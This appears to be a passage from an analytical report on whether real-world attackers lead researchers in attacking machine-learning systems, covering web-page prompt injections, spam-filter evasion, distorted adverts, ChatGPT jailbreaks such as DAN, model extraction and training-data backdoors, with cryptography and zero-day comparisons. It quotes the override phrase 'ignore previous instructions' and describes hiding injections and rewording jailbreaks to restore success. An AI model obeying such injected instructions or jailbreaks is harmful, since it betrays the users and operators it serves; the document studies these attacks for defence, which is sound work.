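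Most of the injections were crude. Khodayari and colleagues grouped them into 363 templates and found that 54 of these covered 95% of cases. The most common template was an instruction to ignore the model's existing instructions and return random numbers. About 99% of the injections were meant to replace the model's task outright. The writers took more care to hide them, and 87% were invisible to an ordinary visitor. Just over half were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and browsers don't display. Others were in tiny type or in a colour close to the background.

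To see whether the injections worked, the team asked 13 language models to summarise pages containing 100 of them, each page in four formats. The models followed the hidden instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, a format that removes the clues that a passage was hidden. Commercial models whose parameters are not public followed the instruction in 5 of 800 runs. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

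These rates are low partly because some runs produced no answer, so the injection could not work. When the models received the server's complete response, about a quarter of runs ended in an error, usually because the page was too long. But even the 8% is far below the 70% or more that Google's automated attacks achieved against an undefended Gemini 2.0. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, and someone who only wants to annoy a crawler has little reason to optimise the wording. Still, the people who write injections into web pages were not using the best published methods.

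Many also seem to have left their pages unchanged. About two thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then. The study did not report whether the wording had changed, but this looks more like a notice someone put up and forgot than an adaptive attack.

Google reached similar conclusions in April 2026 after searching Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain two to three billion pages. It searched for known phrases, used Gemini to assess whether each passage was out of place, and had people check the results. Most of the prompt injections it found were pranks, advice to AI assistants on how to summarise the page, attempts to promote a business, or efforts to keep AI agents away. One page sent AI readers to a second page that never finished loading. Some promotional text seemed to come from commercial software for improving search rankings,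 so people may already be buying prompt injection as part of a product.

Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data, which seemed less sophisticated than the promotional ones. Researchers had published working prompts for data theft in 2025, but Google saw no significant use of them. In practice, the attackers whose pages Google could find were behind the published research on data theft.

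The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not give the number of pages, so the increase could be dozens of new attacks or thousands.

Both searches began with known phrases, so they could find only attacks that resembled known ones. This is a serious weakness when judging whether attackers are ahead in technique. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed injections that were disguised, in other languages or of a new kind. A site could also show its injection only to AI agents and give Common Crawl a clean page. Neither search covered private email, where someone seeking a particular person's passport number would be more likely to put the instructions.

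Company logs can fill some of these gaps. According to Khodayari and colleagues, the security firm Palo Alto Networks has described injections in its own internet traffic data that were disguised or appeared only when a page ran its code. These are more sophisticated than a plain "ignore previous instructions", though disguise alone is not new. The firm did not estimate how common they were, but its report is a reason to suspect that the two public searches make attackers look less sophisticated than they are.

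### Two readings of a simple attack

Nearly every attack in these records is old, simple or both. One interpretation is that attackers are behind researchers, and that they blur logos and write "ignore previous instructions" because they don't know of anything better, including the gradient-based attacks described in thousands of papers.

The other explanation, which Apruzzese and colleagues favour, is that attackers use the easiest method that works. Pustozerova and colleagues similarly point out that phishing, stolen passwords and tampering with software suppliers are easier and more reliable than an attack optimised against a model.

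A small calculation shows why the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose that a success is worth V to the attacker. A simple method works with probability s and costs c, while an advanced one works with probability s′ and costs c′. An attacker who knows both and wants the most profit will choose the advanced method only if

(s′ − s) · V > c′ − c

Suppose a phishing page earns $500 if it gets past a detector. A crude page, made by cropping the logo, gets past 40% of the time, and a page calculated using gradients gets past 60% of the time. The calculated page earns $100 more on average, so if it costs an extra $150 to make, even an expert in machine learning should crop the logo instead. A phisher who knows no machine learning will also crop the logo, and the two pages will look the same in the detector's logs.

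Konstantin Berlin of Sophos wrote on Twitter that calculating an adversarial example "is not the expensive part". The harder part, he said, is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious mark by which a defender could recognise them all. If he is right, a criminal could understand the mathematics perfectly and still not find it worth using. Berlin gave no figures, but the claim is plausible, because a phisher needs hundreds of pages that get past a detector whose maker is studying them, while Lohn's short program only had to alter one photograph for one model.

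The same explanation does not work for web pages, because copying a published prompt takes almost no effort. The reason there must be the low return. Google suggests this too, noting that AI systems often could not reliably carry out malicious actions even after an injection had succeeded. Until recently, a criminal who took control of someone's web assistant may have been able to do little more than make it produce a strange summary.

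The better of the two explanations is that attackers use whatever method takes the least effort, but the simplicity of their attacks is still some evidence about what they know. If phishers shared a secret method that was both easier than blurring a logo and more effective, they would use it all the time. Some of those pages should then have turned up among the 100, unless the method fooled the detector so thoroughly that no page ever reached an analyst. The logs are therefore some evidence that no such method is widely known, but almost no evidence against a harder one that a few attackers save for valuable targets, since those attackers would rarely appear in a month of ordinary phishing.

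The first reading has a similar problem. The absence of gradient-based attacks from the records doesn't show that attackers are ignorant of them, since anyone can download the code for one. At most, the records show that phishers did not need such attacks.

Phishers may rely on simple tricks because those tricks work, or because they don't know any more advanced methods. Seeing what they do when simple tricks stop working would help show which explanation is right. A security company could improve its detector's ability to read cropped and blurred logos, note the date, and spend the following weeks examining both the pages the detector was unsure about and those it confidently misclassified. If alterations calculated to fool the detector appeared within days, somebody had probably known how to make them all along. A long run of clumsy variations would suggest that the phishers didn't know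 any more advanced methods. They might also move on to a different company's customers, which would fit either explanation.

Attackers' own files would be more direct evidence. Code or messages from a seized computer could show that a gang had tested an advanced method and decided against it, which logs of its attacks could not show. Investigators could also compare how one group attacks a poorly protected shop and a well-defended bank. If the group used more advanced methods on the bank, it chose to use simple ones on the shop.

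Something like this experiment may already be under way for prompt injection. Assistants increasingly have access to email and other tools, which raises V, and Google says that attackers have begun to automate their work with agents, which lowers c′. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated soon. If the theft prompts that researchers published in 2025 become common as assistants gain more access, then low returns had probably held attackers back. If attackers used methods that no researcher had published, that would be evidence that they lead in technique, but a search for known phrases would not find those methods.

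## Cases in which attackers or researchers came first

Searching for known phrases cannot find an unknown method, but past cases can show whether attackers have used methods before anyone published them. Attackers came first in a case if the first recorded malicious use was earlier than the first publication.

### Spam that imitated ordinary mail

The oldest case concerns spam filters that learn from examples. The first papers on them seem to date from 1998, according to Graham (2003), in *Better Bayesian Filtering*. The usual kind, a naive Bayes filter, compares how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, and adds up the evidence:

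score = Σ ln [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate mail)]

A word ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail adds 2.3 to a message's score, and a word ten times as common in legitimate mail subtracts 2.3. The filter blocks a message if its score exceeds a threshold. A spammer who wants to keep the word "mortgage" can try to offset it by adding innocent words, and doesn't need to know the formula to think of this.

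*The Spammer's Compendium* (Graham-Cumming, 2003), a talk given on 17 January 2003, seems to be the earliest dated record of spammers trying to evade learned spam filters. John Graham-Cumming had written POPFile, a free program that sorts email with a naive Bayes filter, and he read a lot of spam to improve it. His talk listed eleven tricks. Some spammers wrote random words in white on a white background. Others split words with invisible code, or hid a whole news article where a mail program would not display it.

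One of the hidden articles reports Iraq's reaction to a United Nations resolution of 8 November 2002, so the spammer must have written that message in the ten weeks before the talk.

The date is more certain than whether the spammers were targeting filters that learn. Graham-Cumming said only that they "seem to have noticed" programs like his. Splitting a word also defeats a simple list of forbidden words, which involves no learning. The hidden news article is better evidence that they were targeting learning filters, because adding innocent text does nothing against such a list. It could still have had another purpose, such as making each copy look different to a filter that recognises repeated messages.

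The first publication is also open to dispute. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), a later review of the subject, quotes a December 2002 essay in which Paul Graham, a programmer who had helped to popularise these filters, discussed the same idea. Graham argued that spammers would need words typical of each recipient's own mail, such as the names of friends, and could not find out what they were. His essay dates from the same ten weeks as the spam, so we can't tell whether the idea appeared first in an essay or in spam.

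Spammers were at least 19 months ahead of academic papers. *Adversarial Classification*, by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, presented the first formal treatment in August 2004, and Biggio and Roli regard it as the first work in adversarial machine learning. Its introduction reports that spammers had already learned to fool naive Bayes filters by inserting innocent words.

The trick may have gained spammers little for part of that time. Graham wrote in *So Far, So Good* (August 2003) that he had been seeing spam aimed specifically at these filters for only a couple of months, and that his own filter still caught more than 99.7% of spam. Misspellings made spam easier to catch. His filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998, because "V1agra" hardly ever appears in legitimate mail.

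Other users had less success by the end of the year. On 16 December, Malayter (2003) told fellow users of SpamBayes, another free filter, in *More "spam of the future" lately?* that messages made of nonsensical sentences and a link were getting past his copy. It gave them a spam score of 10% or less, although he had trained it on each one. In January 2004, a news story on the mailing list Information Security News quoted Anthony Baxter, a SpamBayes developer, who found random text in at least half the spam he looked at. Until recently he had seen it in one or two messages a week.

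### What researchers added to the spammers' trick

Researchers soon had better versions of the attack than the spammers whose messages they received. At a conference in January 2004, Graham-Cumming reported that adding random words to a spam message got only 0.04% of the altered copies past POPFile. He then tried using feedback, sending one user 10,000 messages, each with different random words and a link to a remote image that revealed whether the message had arrived. A second filter, trained on the results, identified a small set of words that could get spam through to that user. He considered the attack impractical because mail programs can stop it by blocking remote images.

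Dalvi and colleagues replaced guessing with calculation. Suppose that a message's score is above the threshold by an amount called the gap. Each possible change i lowers the score by gᵢ and costs the spammer cᵢ, perhaps because it makes the advert less persuasive. The spammer's best plan is to choose the changes that

minimise Σ cᵢ, subject to Σ gᵢ ≥ gap

and to go ahead only if the total cost is less than the value of getting the message delivered. For example, take a message that is 3 points over the threshold. Adding ten innocent words lowers the score by 2 points at a cost of 1. Writing "no charge" instead of "free" lowers it by 1.5 points, also at a cost of 1. Leaving out the price lowers it by 3.5 points but costs 4. The cheapest plan is to make the first two changes, which lower the score by 3.5 points at a cost of 2. With hundreds of possible changes there are far too many combinations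 to check one by one, and Dalvi and colleagues provided an efficient method of approximating the answer.

Earlier work assumed an attacker who knows the spam filter's exact parameters, which a real spammer would not. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and studied how an attacker could reverse engineer a filter to learn enough to attack it.

Graham-Cumming's 2006 review added a poisoning attack. He targeted a filter that trained itself on incoming mail, flooding it with spam messages that each contained one invented eight-letter word. Every new word slightly reduced the filter's estimate of how typical the real spam words were. The attack worked, but it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered. He wanted researchers to continue this work so that they would find and remedy successful attacks before spammers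 discovered them.

Spammers were therefore early to use tricks that anyone could guess, while researchers led on attacks that required feedback or calculation. These sources contain no record of spammers using Graham-Cumming's flood of invented words, and the resources it required would explain why.

### Doctored pictures in illicit adverts

The large Chinese forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging service Sina Weibo prohibit pornography. Advertisers of sex apps and gambling sites still post pornographic images with their contact details written across them, and distort the images to get them past automatic detectors. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) collected just over four million images from the two sites between March and August 2018 and found 4,353 such adverts.

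Their program first looked for text or a QR code, since an advert has to give customers some way to reach the seller. It then located each person and examined that region separately, because an advertiser can't distort everything without losing the customer's interest. Finally, it ran the picture through four widely used detectors, including Google's and Baidu's, and kept it if at least one of them missed it. All four missed 35.6% of the pictures it kept. That figure overstates how often distortion works, because the sample leaves out every picture that all four detectors caught.

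The advertisers had added random noise to 48.9% of the pictures, covered part of 34.8%, rotated 24.9% and blurred 19%, often combining several methods. Yuan and colleagues tried some of these methods on 250 undistorted pornographic pictures. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees did little to hide it from Google's or Yahoo's detector, but rotating it by 45 degrees made it much harder to detect. An advertiser could discover this by trying a few angles.

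The study does not name the people responsible, but it traces their accounts and campaigns. The largest campaign ran from April to July 2018 and used 1,314 accounts to post 1,325 pictures advertising at least seven sex apps. All but 87 of the pictures were versions of the same image. Across the two sites, the advertisers had hijacked some of the accounts from ordinary users.

The collection began in March 2018, so the practice is probably older. Published work on this kind of detector appeared about a year later. In January, *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) still said that the security of such services had received too little attention. In June, *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (2019) covered the sort of simple image changes that the advertisers were already making.

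The advertisers may have been the first to use simple distortions against pornography detectors, but the general idea was not new. Spammers had used noise to obscure text in images in the 2000s, and researchers had fooled image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google in a May 2016 paper. According to *Learning Securely* in Communications of the ACM, the researchers' calculated examples fooled Amazon's classifier 96% of the time and Google's 89% of the time after 800 queries to each.

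### Jailbreaks on public forums

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and people began sharing jailbreaks for it within weeks. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 of them, posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and several websites. The best-known type tells the model to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now", who does not have to follow OpenAI's rules. The earliest DAN prompt in the collection appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023.

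Forum users were very probably the first to share role-playing prompts for ChatGPT, because they could post a discovery the same evening, while a paper takes months. Shen and colleagues first released their study in August 2023. Which research paper came first depends on what counts as a jailbreak, since researchers were testing whether language models would produce harmful text before ChatGPT existed.

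But most of these people published what they found, usually for anyone to read, so they were not attackers in the sense that matters here. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, and Shen and colleagues conclude that most were amateurs. Only 28 accounts shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days. The busiest shared 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days. Criminals used jailbreaks too. The paper cites research that found jailbreaks in underground services built on public models, but it gives no date to show that criminals used them before amateurs did.

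Some Discord users tried to keep their prompts secret. One group of related prompts, which Shen and colleagues call "Anarchy", took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Comments on Discord asked members not to post the prompts on public platforms, where they might be detected. The secret lasted more than three months, even though anyone with an invitation could join the servers, as the researchers did, and members had little to gain from keeping it.

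Some jailbreaks kept working after they were published, so forum users kept an operational lead even though anyone could read their methods. Five prompts succeeded at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. OpenAI's November 2023 update reduced the success rate to below 10% for about 71% of the tested prompts. But changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate on the updated model from 48% to 86%.

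### Prompt injection and copied models

Prompt injection is as easy as jailbreaking, but it seems to have been published well before serious malicious use. The software developer Simon Willison named the technique in September 2022, after people had posted examples on Twitter in which a user typed instructions that overrode the developer's. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could also target other people's assistants by putting instructions in a web page or message that an assistant reads on its user's behalf.

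Jailbreakers borrowed the wording early. By February 2023, prompts on forums had begun telling ChatGPT to ignore its previous instructions, according to Shen and colleagues. But the person typing the prompt was also the person who wanted the answer, so there was no third-party victim.

Khodayari and colleagues found the 13 attempts at data theft in a web archive from October 2025, more than two years after the paper by Greshake and colleagues. Some attempts may be older than the archive, and the search does not show that any succeeded.

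Research on model extraction also preceded the large-scale attacks that companies have alleged. Lowd and Meek's 2005 work on reverse engineering filters was a forerunner, and in 2016 Tramèr and colleagues showed how to copy models from paid online services. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alleged that competitors had collected answers from their language models on a large scale to train models of their own. Outsiders cannot check the account records behind these accusations.

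The alleged copying came about ten years after Tramèr and colleagues published. If the allegations are true, it would show an operational lead, because the copiers would have obtained something valuable from well-resourced defenders. It would show a timing lead only if somebody had copied models this way before 2016.

### Methods that need mathematics

The records described so far contain no confirmed criminal use of gradient-based adversarial examples, although the method has been public since 2013. Ian Goodfellow, an author of one of the 2013 papers, told Communications of the ACM that nobody had looked for such examples much earlier because neural networks then made mistakes all the time, so one more was of no interest. Few attackers would have had a reason to look either, since few valuable systems relied on those networks.

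Yuan and colleagues searched the illicit adverts for such examples, looking for pictures that had got past all four detectors and looked almost undistorted. They found none. This is better evidence than the 100 phishing pages in the commercial detector's logs, because the search covered pictures that had fully evaded detection. To check that their program would not overlook calculated examples, the team made 200 pictures with a leading gradient-based method. All 200 fooled Yahoo's detector, and the program identified 196 of them.

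The four detectors had missed about 1,550 of the adverts. If the researchers would have recognised every calculated example among them, finding none suggests that such examples made up less than about 0.2% of adverts like these, with 95% confidence:

(1 − 0.002)¹⁵⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045

However, an advertiser on Baidu Tieba only needs to fool Baidu's detector. A picture calculated to do that might not have fooled the detectors from Google, Yahoo and a third company, and this search would then have missed it. So the 0.2% applies only to calculated pictures that fooled all four.

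Training-data backdoors are even harder to trace. The attacker adds examples that contain a trigger, such as a small sticker, and labels them with a chosen wrong answer. The trained model works normally unless the input contains the trigger. Researchers at New York University described such backdoors in 2017. The closest incident in the survey by Grosse and colleagues is the one in which retrained systems gave false outputs, but the description is too vague to tell whether there was a trigger. A victim who tests the model on ordinary data would notice nothing wrong, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that there have been none.

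### The dates compared

| Technique | First recorded malicious use | First publication | How certain the dates are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent words in spam | Between 8 November 2002 and 17 January 2003 | December 2002 (essay); August 2004 (academic paper) | Dates firm, but the spammers' purpose is inferred |
| Choosing spam words by feedback | None found | January 2004 | Publication firm; an earlier use is possible |
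| Distorted pornographic adverts | March 2018 | 2019 for these tricks; 2016 for fooling hosted classifiers | Use probably older; publication depends on what counts |
| Jailbreaks of ChatGPT | December 2022, by hobbyists; no date for criminals | August 2023 or earlier | Hobbyists' date firm; first paper uncertain |
| Prompt injection | Attempted theft by October 2025 | September 2022; 2023 for hidden instructions | Publication firm; use may be older, and success is unconfirmed |
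| Model extraction | Large campaigns alleged in 2026 | 2016, with a forerunner in 2005 | Publication firm; use rests on the accusers' word |
| Gradient-based adversarial examples | None confirmed | 2013 | Publication firm; use could have escaped notice |
| Training-data backdoors | None confirmed | 2017 | Earlier papers possible; use very hard to detect |

Attackers, or at least hobbyists, seem to have been early wherever knowledge of the trade was enough. A spammer knows what ordinary mail looks like, and an advertiser knows how much distortion a customer will tolerate. Researchers were first with gradient-based attacks, backdoors and the calculated choice of spam words, which all require some mathematics or at least a systematic experiment.

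Attackers seem to come first when a system keeps them from making money before researchers have studied it. Spam filters were already keeping spammers from reaching customers in 2003, and the Chinese platforms were deleting adverts in 2018. This explains the cases better than ease of attack does. Anyone who can write a sentence can attempt prompt injection, but serious attempts to steal data with it appear in the record years after the method became public. In 2022 there was little to steal through an assistant that could only answer questions. If so, researchers led on gradient-based attacks partly because they were studying neural networks before criminals had any reason to fool one.

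The two explanations lead to different predictions about assistants that can send email or spend money. If mathematics matters more, criminals should now be finding new ways to word an injection but leaving attacks that require calculation to researchers. If money matters more, they should start to develop or buy those attacks too, once simple wording stops working on accounts worth robbing. Eight techniques, several with disputed dates, are too few to show which explanation is right.

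### What the table cannot include

The table also favours researchers because attackers may have used a technique long before the first recorded use. Adding more cases would not correct this bias. Finding an earlier use can only move a technique from the researchers' side to the attackers' side.

Older publications can also turn up, as Graham's essay did, and they favour researchers. But correcting for them probably matters less than correcting for secret attacks, which are much harder to find. Researchers also know about a method for some time before their paper appears, so part of attackers' apparent lead can be the time it takes to write and review a paper. Yuan and colleagues, for example, were collecting pictures in 2018 and published in 2019.

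The missing cases probably differ from the known ones, because some attacks are easier to notice than others. A spammer has to send the trick to thousands of strangers, including some who write spam filters. The message with the hidden news article had circulated for at most ten weeks when Graham-Cumming publicly described its method. The illicit adverts were posted on busy public forums. By contrast, somebody who extracts a model sends queries that may look like a customer's and keeps the copy on a private computer. A backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger.

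The methods for which researchers seem to have been first are thus often the ones that attackers could most easily have used unnoticed. This could partly explain the apparent link with mathematics. Crude alterations are easier to see than calculated ones, so even if criminals had used both equally early, the table would still contain more early dates for the crude ones.

Yuan and colleagues' search partly answers this objection, because their program could find calculated examples and they looked among attacks that had worked. But it covered two Chinese websites for about five months, and the advertisers there already had easy methods that worked. The records described here include no comparable search for backdoors or early model copying. The "Anarchy" prompts show that a group trying to keep a secret can do so for months, even if strangers can join. Their 109 days of secrecy are on record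 only because the prompts eventually leaked and researchers were already in the group, so a better-kept secret would be missing from the table.

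## How large an unseen lead could be

Some secrets in other fields have come out, usually because the people who kept them decided years later to reveal them. These cases are relevant to the argument's fourth premise, that attackers do not publish what they find. Secrecy gives attackers a lasting lead only if researchers take a long time to discover the same things independently.

### Public-key encryption

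Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key, and armed forces struggled to manage all the keys they needed. James Ellis writes in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everybody at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, thought sharing a key was unavoidable. He changed his mind when he read a wartime Bell Telephone report, which proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and then subtract it. An eavesdropper could not remove the noise, even though the two speakers shared no secret.

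In January 1970, Ellis proved in a classified report that written messages could in principle work the same way. In this method, now called public-key encryption, the recipient gives out a key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and keeps a different key for decrypting it.

A workable method came from Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973). The recipient picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, and gives out only their product, N. The sender raises the message M to the power N and sends the remainder after dividing by N:

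D = M^N mod N

With P = 5 and Q = 7, N is 35, and the message 2 becomes 2³⁵ mod 35, which is 18. Someone who knows P and Q can work out two decoding powers, here 5 and 3. Dividing 18⁵ by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, and so does dividing 18³ by 5. The only number below 35 that fits both remainders is 2, the original message. An eavesdropper would first have to factor N into P and Q, which is easy for 35 but impractical when the primes are large enough.

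In 1977, three researchers at MIT described essentially the same method, now called RSA. The table compares the dates of the classified papers and the first open ones. It also includes differential cryptanalysis, a code-breaking method that IBM kept secret.

| Discovery | In secret | In the open | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | About 6 years 5 months |
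| Method based on prime numbers (RSA) | 20 November 1973 | 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Simple key exchange (Diffie–Hellman) | 10 August 1976 | November 1976 | At least 3 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990, with partial results in 1988 | 14 to 16 years |

GCHQ's lead on key exchange was longer than three months. Malcolm Williamson, a third GCHQ mathematician, had described a more cumbersome scheme in January 1974, and Ellis says that Williamson wrote up the simpler one "much later than he thought of it".

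GCHQ also misjudged how close its rivals were. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's history for the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes a classified paper from July 1976 in which Ellis commented on the work of Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman. They had just proposed public-key encryption at a conference, and Ellis thought they had little idea how to make it work. They worked it out about a month later. By 1982 Diffie had heard enough about GCHQ's work to ask Ellis how he had invented it, but Ellis deflected the question. GCHQ did not reveal that it had been first until December 1997.

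GCHQ gained little from its lead. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks recalls that the agency seriously considered using his method and correctly decided that it was too expensive at the time. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, says GCHQ missed digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message and are now one of the main uses of public-key cryptography. Soldiers already knew from the chain of command whom to trust, so military cryptographers had little reason to think about messages between strangers. Academics also invented another family of public-key methods that, by Ellis's account, nobody at GCHQ had anticipated.

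### The secret behind a public standard

An IBM team designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977. DES encrypts 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds. Each round combines part of the message with part of the key and looks up the result in eight tables called S-boxes.

Anyone who tries to follow a message through the rounds soon gets lost, because unknown key bits enter every time. Differential cryptanalysis follows the difference between two messages instead. Let a and b be matching parts of the two messages, k the key bits, and ⊕ an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. Then

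(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

and the key has dropped out. The tables also turn certain input differences into certain output differences more often than chance would. In the first table, the input difference 110100 produces the output difference 0010 for eight of the 32 possible pairs, whereas an even spread would give two. An attacker who gets the target machine to encrypt enough chosen pairs will find some that followed a likely pattern through all the rounds, and can use these to work out the key.

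In July 1990, Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* presented differential cryptanalysis as a new type of attack. It broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. In 1994, Coppersmith's *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* disclosed that the IBM team had known the method since at least 1974 and had chosen DES's tables to resist it. Against all 16 rounds, the attack needs the target machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considers infeasible.

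After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the reasons for the design secret. The method worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries if IBM had published it.

The GCHQ papers are dated, but the 1974 date relies on the word of Coppersmith, who helped design DES. The DES tables, public since the 1970s, support his account, because other researchers had already inferred several of his design rules from them.

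IBM used its secret for defense, and the GCHQ group's job was to protect British communications, so knowledge kept secret for years was not necessarily used in attacks. The NSA could presumably have used differential cryptanalysis against foreign ciphers, which would have given it a technique lead in this report's sense, but Coppersmith gives no example.

Both cases are famous because the secret lead was real, so they show how long such a lead can last but not how common such leads are.

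### How long software flaws stay secret

Software offers something closer to a sample. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists. In 2017 the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, published a study of more than 200 zero-days dating from 2002 to 2016, obtained from a group that finds such flaws. Their average life expectancy was 6.9 years, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). SiliconANGLE reported in *Rand finds that unknown 'zero-day' flaws hang around a long time* (2017) that a quarter lasted less than 1.51 years and a quarter more than 9.5.

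Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes a study that found a 5.7% chance of somebody else independently discovering a given flaw within a year, and a less than 1% chance within 90 days. According to the study, its collection of flaws was small and might be unusual.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more rediscovery, with rates of 12.7% overall, 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android phones. The two studies looked at different flaws. RAND's came from a group that kept them private, while Herr and colleagues counted from when somebody first disclosed a flaw. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of that disclosure. Perhaps several people were searching the same new code, or the flaws were easy to find. A flaw that nobody else finds in the first month may stay secret much longer.

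If 5.7% of secret flaws became known every year, half would be known after almost 12 years, compared with about five years at a rate of 12.7%. Neither rate is constant in practice, and RAND's flaws became public faster than the first figure implies, since a quarter were public within 1.51 years. Logan Brown of Exodus Intelligence, a seller of zero-days, disputed even RAND's shorter estimate. He told Motherboard, in *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, that in his experience the average was closer to one year and the maximum three.

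These figures describe particular mistakes in particular programs, and most such mistakes are of kinds that researchers already know well. Someone who finds a new mistake has not necessarily found a new method. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is a private jailbreak for one chatbot. A lead in technique is more like knowing about differential cryptanalysis, a general way of finding attacks, before others do. There is no similar collection of secret methods from which to calculate an average.

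### Whether the comparison carries over

In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, Schneier (2020) compares research on attacking models with academic code-breaking in the 1990s. He notes that the NSA and its foreign counterparts had been breaking codes in secret for far longer than universities had been breaking them. But he argues that attackers seldom break encryption in practice, because the software around it is so much weaker. He expects attacks on machine learning systems to target the surrounding software for the same reason. To make a car misread a stop sign, someone could put specially designed stickers on the sign, or break into the car's system and swap the labels for "stop" and "45 mi/h". A thief could copy a model through thousands of queries, or steal it from the computer that stores it.

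If he is right, most criminals have little reason to do secret research on models, so they are less likely to have a lead in technique. Intelligence agencies studied codes despite the same reasoning, however. Schneier explains that they can collect encrypted messages without touching anyone's computer and decrypt them at leisure, whereas they have to hack computers one at a time. He places attacks on models between the two. The attacker sends the model ordinary-looking inputs, which is safer than breaking into a computer, and one method may work on many systems. An agency could want a private stock of such methods for these reasons.

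Schneier adds that the analogy "only goes so far", because machine learning is much less well understood than cryptography. This lack of understanding leaves more for an agency to discover in secret, but it also makes attacks easy to find, so researchers may soon find the same ones.

Far more people are now searching in public. Ellis describes cryptography as an unusual science whose professionals normally work in closed communities. The open literature on attacks against models is large but uneven. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a July 2022 workshop of specialists from companies, universities and government. By some counts, according to the report, adversarial machine learning made up less than 1% of academic research on AI, and much of that work concerned a few kinds of attack, such as adversarial examples. Researchers often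 assumed, for instance, that an attacker could change individual pixels. A method is more likely to stay secret in the areas that researchers have neglected.

Inventing a method also takes skilled people, data and computing power. The developers of the most capable closed models have by far the best access to them, since they hold the parameters and usage records. Their staff may well know unpublished attacks, but they are defenders. Among attackers, a large state agency could probably hire comparable specialists and buy the computers, but the number it employs to attack models is not public. A criminal gang can download an open-weight model and use AI agents to improve published attacks. *Claudini* showed that agents can make such improvements, but they rarely produced new ideas.

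Models also change much faster than encryption standards. DES was still in use in 1994, so a secret method for attacking ciphers like it could stay useful for many years. Musser and colleagues point out that a weakness in a model may disappear when the owner retrains the model on new data, which some companies do often. Companies may also adapt a shared model for each device, so that an attack on one copy fails on another.

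A general attack method can outlast such changes. Most of the attack texts developed against Google's Gemini 2.0 failed on Gemini 2.5, but the programs that wrote them could still produce new ones that worked. Some weaknesses also persist. Musser and colleagues warn that companies may keep using models with known flaws because retraining may be too expensive or may not solve the problem.

A general method that stays secret for 16 years therefore seems much less likely in machine learning than it was in cryptography. A lead of a few years, like those of GCHQ, is easier to imagine, at least for an agency working on a topic that academics find unfashionable. A private jailbreak could easily stay secret for as long as it works, which may be only months. These judgements rest on analogy, since nobody has measured how long secret leads last in this field.

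### Why an attack might go unreported

A victim may not realise that an attack has happened. Musser and colleagues explain that spotting an attack on a model can require knowledge of machine learning that many security teams lack. Even an expert may be unsure what counts as an attack. For example, someone who wears sunglasses in front of a facial-recognition camera may be trying to fool it or may only be shielding their eyes from the sun.

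Companies that notice an attack may have little incentive to tell anyone. According to Musser and colleagues, information about attacks rarely reached other companies, customers or the government, and several workshop participants from industry and government said they would benefit from regular exchanges. Musser and colleagues expected the problem to go mostly unnoticed until long after attackers had succeeded. The workshop took place before ChatGPT was released, so awareness has probably improved since.

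The law may not require a report either. In 2023, Musser and colleagues found that the United States had no comprehensive cybersecurity law with clear duties for most companies. They also doubted that the main federal law against hacking covered every attack on a model. Many of its provisions require unauthorised access to a computer, which sending a doctored picture to a public service may not involve. They thought other laws probably made malicious attacks illegal, but a company that can't tell which crime has occurred is less likely to call the police.

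The European Union has gone further. Pustozerova and colleagues describe two duties under its AI Act:

- Since 2 August 2026, providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, have had to report serious incidents. Another law has postponed the main requirements for these systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.
- Providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

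The postponed requirements include the rules on keeping logs, so a provider may have to report an incident before the law requires it to keep the records that would explain it. The reports go to authorities, and researchers may not see them. An attack that blurs a logo to get a phishing page past a detector would probably fall under neither duty.

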